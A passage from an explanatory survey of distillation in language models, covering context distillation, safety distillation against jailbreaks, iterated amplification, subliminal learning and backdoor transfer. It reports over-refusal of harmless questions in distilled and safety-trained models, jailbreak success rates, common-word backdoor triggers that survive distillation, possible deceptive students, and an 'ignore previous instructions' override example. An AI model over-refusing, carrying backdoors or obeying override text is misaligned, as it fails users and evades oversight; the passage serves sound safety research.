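A model can also write the prompt. Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write general lessons from its own attempts at mathematics problems, without seeing the correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 77.6% with the lessons in its prompt, and to 79.7% after on-policy distillation. Putting these lessons in smaller models' prompts could lower their accuracy, but distilling from Qwen3-8B with the lessons in its prompt raised it. A prompt that is too difficult for the student to use may still work as the teacher's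 prompt.

### Supplying the prompt again

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Returns* that a student that has absorbed a prompt often becomes less accurate when given the prompt again. They tested 14 combinations of models and tasks after on-policy context distillation, and restoring the prompt clearly lowered accuracy in eight of them. After distillation, Llama-3.2-3B answered 74.8% of medical questions correctly without the prompt but only 65.3% with it. Before distillation, the prompt had raised the model's accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. Of the questions the student answered correctly without the prompt, it got 15.7% wrong when the prompt was restored.

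This can happen because the loss controls only what the student does without the prompt, while the same weight changes also affect what it does with the prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second term, β·KL(q(·|x) ‖ q(·|x, c)), which trains the prompted student to match the unprompted one. They treat the unprompted distribution q(·|x) as a constant in this term, so that only the prompted behavior moves. The term requires one more pass through the student per training step. For Llama-3.2-3B, it raised accuracy with the prompt to 75.3% and cut the share of overturned answers to 1.6%. That share fell in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average drop over all 14 was 7.2 percentage points.

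The extra term can hurt performance when the student has not fully absorbed the prompt. In one navigation game, a student won 73.4% of games without its hints and 86.5% with them. The extra term reduced the win rate with hints to 70.1%. All of these experiments used one random seed, so small differences are uncertain, but the large ones are a good reason to test a distilled model both with and without its old prompt, especially since customers may well add a similar one.

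### Distilling refusals

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a student on a safer model's refusals helps the student resist jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 such prompts in ten languages. They then used sequence distillation to train three small models on the text, updating only about 0.5% of each model's parameters.

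They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o judging the responses. The teacher gave unsafe responses to 3.1% of these prompts. The table gives the students' unsafe response rates and their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both as percentages.

| Student | Measure | Before | All responses | Simple refusals only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
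| Llama-3-8B | Unsafe | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| | GSM8K | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Unsafe | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| | GSM8K | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unsafe | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| | GSM8K | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

Training on all of the responses made Gemma more than four times as likely to respond unsafely, an increase of 16.6 percentage points. Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's could have been due to chance. Updating all of Gemma's parameters instead of a small share gave a similar result, 19.8%.

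Much of the damage seems to come from what Zhang and colleagues call "boundary" refusals, in which o1-mini engaged with the subject instead of simply declining, for example by discussing a controversial historical event or steering a role-play away from danger. Another model classified 33.1% of the responses as boundary cases and 57.2% as simple refusals. A small student trained on boundary refusals may learn to engage with dangerous requests without learning to judge how far to go, as a capable teacher can.

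Training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training and roughly halved the damage to Gemma's safety. Some of the improvement may come from less training, since keeping only simple refusals removed over 40% of the data. The drop in mathematics performance hardly changed, so the boundary cases do not explain it. A more likely cause is the narrow training set, which contained only responses to safety prompts and gave the students no practice working through problems.

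Safety scores can be misleading when a model doesn't give meaningful answers. In Swahili and Javanese, which were absent from the training data, Qwen's responses became more coherent and more often unsafe. Some of its earlier responses had seemed safe only because they didn't meaningfully answer the question.

### Learning from a safety-prompted copy

Models often have some ability to refuse harmful requests but do not use it reliably. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to strengthen this ability in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The "safety tax" is the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training. In their method, OPSA, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an added instruction that encourages refusal for harmful requests and a helpful answer for harmless ones. The student writes its responses without this instruction,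 and training moves its token probabilities toward the teacher's, using an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL divergence.

This training signal is strongest on the tokens that determine whether the model complies. On harmful requests, the difference between a safety-prompted teacher and the original model peaked in the first ten tokens and was largest on words such as "Sure" and "Here". Ordinary training on a fixed refusal weights all tokens equally, including hundreds that come after the ones that determine compliance.

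The method depends on an instruction that changes the teacher's behavior. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured the "teacher flip rate" of each, the share of harmful requests for which it changed the model's response from unsafe to safe. They trained three models with three instructions each, whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful responses after training. Measuring the flip rate requires no training, so testing a possible teacher this way takes little compute.

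Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with two methods that train on fixed text and draw on the same set of prompts. One uses responses from a larger external teacher with 70 billion parameters. The other uses responses that the student wrote after being told to refuse harmful requests, and a filter then removed unsafe ones. Each cell gives the average rate of harmful responses on three tests, followed by average accuracy on five reasoning and programming tests, both in percent.

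| Model | Before | External teacher's text | Student's own text | OPSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 51.7 | 46.7 / 39.1 | 19.0 / 44.3 | 15.4 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 71.4 | 40.5 / 66.3 | 13.8 / 67.8 | 3.9 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 84.0 | 34.0 / 84.3 | 1.1 / 83.3 | 1.9 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 61.2 | 51.1 / 59.8 | 42.0 / 57.6 | 32.3 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 73.0 | 34.4 / 69.5 | 10.0 / 71.1 | 8.8 / 71.8 |

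Averaged over the five models, OPSA reduced harmful responses from 54.1% to 12.5%, while reasoning accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 67.9%. However, the models also refused about 7% of harmless requests on average, up from under 1%.

OPSA's protection against determined attackers was uneven. It worked best against attacks that force the response to begin with compliant words, and none of these succeeded against the two larger Qwen models. Against PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request until it works, OPSA did worse than training on a fixed set of the student's own text for three of five models. Collections of jailbreaks written by people still worked if an attacker could try them all. For Qwen3-8B, 0.7% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded for 61.6% of the harmful tasks.

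OPSA and the o1-mini study are not enough to conclude that a model should learn safety from itself rather than from another model. The two studies used different students, prompts and tests, and Fu and colleagues' training data included harmless requests. In their own comparison, the external teacher's text made four of the five models safer. Replacing that text with the student's own filtered responses brought the largest improvement, lowering the average rate of harmful responses from 41.3% to 17.2%. Moving to OPSA lowered it by another 4.7 points, but that step changed both the text and the training signal. Together with the results for simple refusals, these findings suggest that choosing and filtering the responses matters at least as much as the distillation method.

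### Iterated amplification

All of these teachers are limited to what some existing model can already do with the right instructions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to keep producing better teachers. The proposal, called iterated amplification or iterated distillation and amplification, repeats one update:

A := Distill(Amplify(H, A))

In Amplify(H, A), a human H works with many copies of the current model A. Distill then trains a new, faster model to do what this team does. The aim is to exceed human ability without writing down a goal for the model to maximize, since a powerful model might satisfy a slightly wrong goal in harmful ways.

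The closest precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go. Its neural network assigns a probability to each possible move. In the amplification step, a search program uses these probabilities to explore many continuations of the game and arrives at a better distribution over moves. In the distillation step, the network trains on that distribution as soft targets, which makes the next search stronger. Researchers call this method expert iteration. In Go, however, the rules determine who has won, and the network also learns to predict the winner. Christiano's scheme has no such external standard and relies on the human's judgment about how to divide a task and combine the results.

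For example, a person might train a personal assistant in rounds. In the first round, A₀ learns by imitation to write emails and arrange meetings as that person would. The person then works with many copies of A₀, asking one to find a time for a client's weekly meeting, another to order lunch and another to balance the client's budget. The team does better work than the person could alone, and A₁ learns to produce the team's results directly. In the second round, the person works with copies of A₁. Each copy can do a job that previously needed the whole team, so the person can hand out larger jobs, and A₂ learns from the results.

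The growth can be fast. If the first model is useless and the human consults two copies in each round, then after n rounds a perfect imitator does the work of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 people after ten rounds. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the limit of this process as a massive tree of humans consulting each other. The safety of that limit depends on what those humans do, and its usefulness depends on whether people can break every important problem into easier parts.

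### Whether distillation preserves alignment

The scheme assumes that if the team acts in the user's interests, the model trained to imitate it will too. The argument is that narrow imitation adds no new behavior, so an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. If amplification also preserves alignment, every later model inherits it, and each round only requires an already aligned overseer to train a slightly more capable student.

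Critics object that training does not produce exact copies. A learner powerful enough to imitate a person closely might develop aims of its own and behave well only during training. Hubinger notes that a useful student must compress what the team does, and that it could become more capable than the team in the process. In Hubinger's version of the scheme, the human therefore inspects each new model for deception, with help from the previous one. This may fail if hiding deception is easier than detecting it. The o1-mini experiment shows that even one round of imitation can lose much of a teacher's safety, at least when the student is small and the training text is badly chosen.

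Ordinary errors could also build up. Suppose that each answer requires two correct answers from the previous model, and that each distillation independently spoils 1% of answers. After six rounds, accuracy would be 0.99⁶³, or about 53%. A human who checks the answers could raise the accuracy, but only by noticing mistakes.

The argument from imitation also does not cover every version of the scheme. The team could score the student's outputs instead of providing examples, and train the student to maximize the score. The student might then find outputs that the team rates highly but would never have produced, which is the kind of new behavior imitation was supposed to exclude. Christiano expected many important applications to use rewards, so the version with the strongest safety argument may not be the one developers most want to use.

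### The 2018 experiments

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the training process on five algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network and applying a permutation (a fixed reshuffling) up to 64 times. A short program that divided questions into parts replaced the human. For example, it split the question of where an item ends up after 2k reshuffles into where the item would be after k and where an item in that position would be after k more.

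Four processes ran at the same time.

1. The program answered sample questions with the help of the current model, and the researchers recorded its subquestions and answers.
2. A second model learned to imitate the program from these records.
3. The second model, again with help from the current one, answered many more questions.
4. The main model trained to predict those answers directly.

The main model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. It also needed far less expert help, since the program demonstrated its method only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Accuracy was slightly lower on questions with more levels of subquestions, but these errors did not stop the model from learning the harder questions. Christiano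 and colleagues stabilized the process by having an average of the model's recent versions answer the subquestions, which served much the same purpose as Ye and colleagues' frozen teacher.

These experiments show that a model can learn from a teacher built from earlier versions of itself, even when nobody supplies the final answers. They do not show whether people can break real problems, such as designing a transit system, into smaller ones, or whether a model could learn to imitate how they do it. Every question had a single correct answer that a program could compute, so the experiments could not test whether a person's values would survive repeated distillation.

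## Testing what the student did and did not inherit

A good teacher does not guarantee a good student. Some students became less safe after training on a safer model's refusals. Besides the student's accuracy on the target task, a developer needs to know how closely it copies the teacher's predictions, which general tendencies it picked up along with the task, and whether it behaves differently under rare conditions.

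### Fidelity

Born-again networks outperformed their teachers, which exact copies could not have done, so fidelity and accuracy can diverge. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured fidelity mainly by top-1 agreement, the share of inputs for which teacher and student rank the same class first. A small network for handwritten digits reached over 99% agreement with a teacher of the same design. On CIFAR-100, the best student agreed with its teacher, an ensemble of five networks, on only 86% of test images.

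Even 86% is too high an estimate of how much the student learned from that particular teacher, because two accurate models agree on many inputs just by both being right. If one is 75% accurate and the other 95%, they must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a second student in the same way from a different teacher and measured its agreement with the first teacher, which was often nearly as high as the first student's. Only the amount by which the first student's agreement exceeds the second's is evidence of copying.

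The student also failed to match its teacher when the two had the same architecture and were compared on the images used to train the student, so the student's size and a shortage of training images do not fully explain the problem. The two agreed on 79.0% of those images after 300 epochs and 83.3% after 5,000. The student had settled into a different solution. It still failed to match the teacher when its starting weights were a blend of 25% the teacher's final weights and 75% random ones, but when the teacher's share was 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights made no difference. High fidelity is therefore much easier to get when the student begins as a copy of the teacher, as it does in most context distillation.

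Students that more closely matched a teacher of their own size were less accurate, while those that more closely matched an ensemble were slightly more accurate. The student that matched an ensemble most closely was also always the best calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities came closest to how often it was right.

Language models show a similar gap. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The smallest improved by about 10% on mathematics, but more accurate students did not reliably agree more with their teachers, and even students that performed well did not always reproduce the teacher's reasoning steps. The paper compared reasoning by word overlap, which gives a student a lower score for making the same argument in different words. Still, checking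 the teacher's reasoning does not establish that the student reasons the same way.

A student can also fail to inherit the teacher's uncertainty. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained small GPT-2 students on one sampled answer per biomedical question, and the students' answers varied less than the teacher's. With five sampled answers per question, the students' variability tracked the teacher's more closely, though still weakly (R² rose from 0.07 to 0.14). Slight changes to the starting weights also produced noticeably different students. These models are tiny by current standards, but the checks are easy to repeat on larger ones by sampling several answers to each prompt from both models and training more than one student.

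### Dispositions in ordinary answers

A student that often disagrees with its teacher can still absorb the teacher's general tendencies. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two teachers by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios that end in a decision. One learned to accept a risk of harm to people and the other to avoid it. On ManagerBench, a test in which an AI agent must choose between its assigned goal and people's safety, the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of scenarios and the harm-avoiding one in 56.3%. The fine-tuning hardly changed their general knowledge.

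Both teachers then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained students on the correct answers. This text contained no harmful requests or refusals. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, so none shared the teachers' base model. Each shifted toward the disposition of whichever teacher it learned from. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers, 31.0% after training on the other teacher's, and 45.6% after training on those of an unmodified Qwen3-32B.

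To find out what carried the disposition, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, which the teacher that wrote the text would pick but the other teacher, given the same preceding text, would not. These tokens made up about 2% of the text and were mostly ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". The researchers then left out of the training loss either these tokens or, as a control, the same number of random tokens. The table gives harm avoidance in percent.

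| Student | Tokens left out | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7 | 31.0 | 27.7 |
| | Random | 58.1 | 31.0 | 27.1 |
| | Divergence | 51.3 | 31.7 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5 | 28.0 | 23.5 |
| | Random | 53.6 | 27.5 | 26.1 |
| | Divergence | 46.3 | 36.8 | 9.5 |

A small share of the tokens clearly accounted for much of the effect, but the filter is a weaker remedy than the gaps suggest. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the change came from the student of the harm-avoiding teacher, and the student of the harm-accepting teacher hardly improved. Finding divergence tokens also requires a second version of the teacher with the opposite disposition, which a developer auditing an unfamiliar model will not have.

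Having a different model rewrite the answers did not remove the gap either. Preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, raised harm avoidance in the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen student from 31.0% to 39.3%, still below the 52.1% that the unmodified teacher's student reached with the same treatment.

The effect varied with the teacher. When Tang and Yen built both teachers from a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, the differences between students were smaller, and they almost vanished for Granite. Two standard tests of refusal showed no consistent pattern by teacher, even for students of the Qwen teachers. This is unsurprising, because the two teachers themselves scored about the same on those tests, but a developer who tested only refusals would have missed the change.

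A student can inherit a teacher's behavior without training on text the teacher wrote. After on-policy distillation from the harm-avoiding teacher, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 35.8% of scenarios, compared with 28.4% after distillation from the harm-accepting one. For Granite, the figures were 42.5% and 33.4%.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger version of the same effect, in which the training data have no visible connection to the trait. They called it subliminal learning.

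1. Give a model a system prompt stating that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers, and discard any response that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, without the prompt, on these lists.
4. Fine-tune a second copy on lists from the unprompted model, as a control.
5. Ask both copies for their favorite animal.

A student trained on number lists from an owl-loving teacher names owls more often. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B with other animals and extended it to people. After training on lists from a teacher prompted about Donald Trump, the Qwen student mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could barely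 distinguish lists from a teacher with a trait from control lists, so inspecting the data would not have revealed the trait.

However, the effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and chess moves transmitted traits less well than numbers. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the target animal, including those trained on lists from teachers with prompts about dogs, tigers and elephants.

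Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest that a prompt about owls changes the teacher's numbers through accidental connections in its weights, unrelated to the meaning of "owl". On this account, only a student with the same connections can link the numbers to owls. To test this, they added random noise to the original weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise should have weakened the transfer if the connections were meaningful, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

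Tang and Yen's results need a further explanation, because their students had different base models from the teachers. Full sentences probably also carry cues, such as cautious wording, that any language model can pick up. This might explain why the studies disagree about paraphrasing. Hadley and Gultepe say that paraphrasing destroys the signal, which fits a signal made of accidental connections, while the dispositions in Tang and Yen's answers survived rewriting.

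Harmful traits can spread in the same way as a fondness for owls. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers on harmful responses about medicine or sports until they responded harmfully to 83.3% of test prompts on average. Students based on the same Llama model then trained on harmless prompts, and another model removed any harmful text the teacher wrote. The table gives the students' harmful response rates in percent. The original model's rate was 6.7%.

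| Method | Harmless prompts on varied subjects | Mathematics problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence distillation | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Logit distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |

Logit distillation transferred the most harmful behavior with both kinds of prompt. It raised the rate of harmful answers to 21.8% even when the training text was the reference solutions to the mathematics problems, which the teacher had not written. The teacher also determined where the harm appeared. A Qwen student whose teacher was trained on harmful medical tutoring gave harmful answers to 61.5% of medical tutoring prompts, even though the text came from a different model trained on harmful sports summaries. When the two models swapped roles, the rate was 5.0%. An aligned teacher also restored harmful students almost to their original behavior. Askin and colleagues conclude that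 the teacher sets the direction of the change and the data control its size.

Some students inherit little of the damage to their teacher until that damage is severe. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed refusal in teachers by altering their internal activations, then trained students from the same model on the teachers' answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. A Qwen2.5 teacher that complied with 92% of harmful requests produced a student that complied with 60%, compared with 6% for a control. A Llama-2 teacher that complied with 45% produced a student that complied with only 5%, but when the teacher complied with 97%, the student complied with 33%. A student that passes a safety test may therefore have had a teacher damaged almost enough to make the student fail, which is a good reason to test the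 teacher as well.

The most promising countermeasure is to hold the student close to its original behavior early in training. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty, λ·KL(original model‖student), to the ordinary loss. They kept λ at 1 for the first of three epochs, then reduced it steadily to zero. When students trained on worked mathematics solutions from teachers prompted to favor an animal, the penalty cut the average rise in the probability of naming that animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. The average gain in mathematics accuracy fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points, although one Llama model lost over 7 points. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well. The tests covered only animal preferences and a habit of answering in French, so it is unknown whether the method also stops harmful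 traits.

### Hidden triggers and benchmark answers

A conditional behavior is harder to find, because the student behaves normally until a particular input appears. A backdoor is a conditional behavior that someone planted deliberately. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and trained other teachers on the questions or training data of two science benchmarks, GPQA and ARC-Challenge. They distilled the teachers into four students, using either number lists or answers to 3,000 general questions. The table gives percentages averaged over the students, and its backdoor results are for the trigger that transferred best.

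| Measure | Before | Numbers, text only | Numbers, logits | Answers, text only | Answers, logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals with trigger | 0.8 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 57.5 |
| GPQA accuracy | 26.3 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 72.7 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.9 | 75.2 |

Text distillation hardly transferred the backdoor, but logit distillation on general answers raised one Gemma student's refusals to 85.5%. Both methods transferred benchmark knowledge. The GPQA gains are weak evidence of this, since the students began near the 25% expected from guessing and most results come from a single training run. ARC-Challenge is a better test. The smallest Qwen student rose from 50.0% to 57.3% after training on text answers from a teacher that had been trained on the benchmark, and fell to 49.2% with a teacher that had not. A high benchmark score may therefore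 reflect the teacher's training data, even if the student's own data contain none of the questions.

Arithmetic helps explain why distilling from text and distilling from logits give different results. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, a transfer set of 3,000 prompts has a 97% chance of not containing it. Without the trigger, the teacher writes almost exactly what a clean model would, though its probabilities may differ slightly. If part of the trigger appears in 300 prompts and raises the chance of a refusal to 0.1% in each, the text will probably contain no refusals, but logit distillation trains the student on that 0.1% all 300 times. This fits the finding that the most transferable trigger was made of common words: "name", "difference" and "many". Knowledge of a whole subject, by contrast, can affect the teacher's choices at many positions in any text.

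Training on text alone therefore lowers the risk from backdoors but does not rule them out. Mansurov and colleagues borrowed the idea of common-word triggers from De Muri and colleagues, who had designed theirs to survive sequence distillation. The measured transfer also depends on how refusals are scored. The students usually worded their refusals differently from the teacher, so a search for the teacher's exact refusal sentence found no transfer, even in the student that refused 85.5% of the time.

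### Wider effects of distilling reasoning

A distilled model's behavior can change without anyone planting a trait. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as DeepSeek's R1 students, which were distilled from reasoning teachers, with ordinary instruction-tuned models. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
| --- | --- | --- |
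| Toxicity score, neutral prompt | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral prompt | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5 | 32.0 |
| Private details leaked after examples of leaking | 96.5 | 49.7 |
| Refusals of questions about events after training | 24.5 | 8.2 |

Privacy improved, toxicity changed little, and the other results got worse. The distilled models refused far more harmless questions but also attempted more questions whose answers they could not know. On a set of adversarial prompts, the safety score fell from 80% to 20%. A single overall safety score would hide these differences. The comparison leaves out the teachers, so it does not show that the students inherited these traits. DeepSeek also built its smallest student from a mathematics model that lacked the instruction tuning of the model it is compared with here, so that student may never have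 had some of the safety it appears to have lost.

### Distillation as a way to remove things

Since students copy imperfectly, researchers have also tried to use distillation to keep students from inheriting unwanted properties. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which trains a student on high-temperature soft targets to protect it from adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes. Carlini and Wagner soon developed stronger attacks that worked as well on distilled networks as on ordinary ones.

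Unlearning aims to remove a particular ability from a model, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, but a little fine-tuning usually brings the ability back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then distilled the English-only model into both the bilingual model and a network with random weights. Both students learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, even on Korean text. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster, evidently because its weights had kept the ability.

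The remedy is to apply an unlearning method and then distill the resulting model into a randomly initialized network. In tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, these students relearned the removed ability much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never learned it.

This is consistent with the evidence that hidden traits survive distillation, because the students start with different things. A student in the owl experiment already has a concept of owls, so training only has to shift a preference. A network with random weights would have to learn Korean from a teacher whose outputs no longer contain any. Such a network therefore does not inherit abilities that the teacher's outputs do not reveal, but it can still inherit a disposition that affects the teacher's everyday answers.

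Training a new network takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise and repairing it by distillation. Adding more noise made the removal more robust but increased the computation needed for the repair. At the strongest setting, the removal was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computation. Robust removal conflicts with fidelity, because starting a student close to the teacher's weights makes it easier to match to the teacher but also preserves anything hidden in them.

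Distilling into the same weights can still protect against simpler attacks. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to behave as if a prompt had told it to withhold certain knowledge, in this case about Harry Potter. When a model was given the actual prompt, an instruction to ignore previous instructions raised its recall score from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the original model's 40.0. The distilled model's score stayed low because it had no prompt to override. Lee and colleagues' results with a bilingual student suggest that fine-tuning would be a much harder test.
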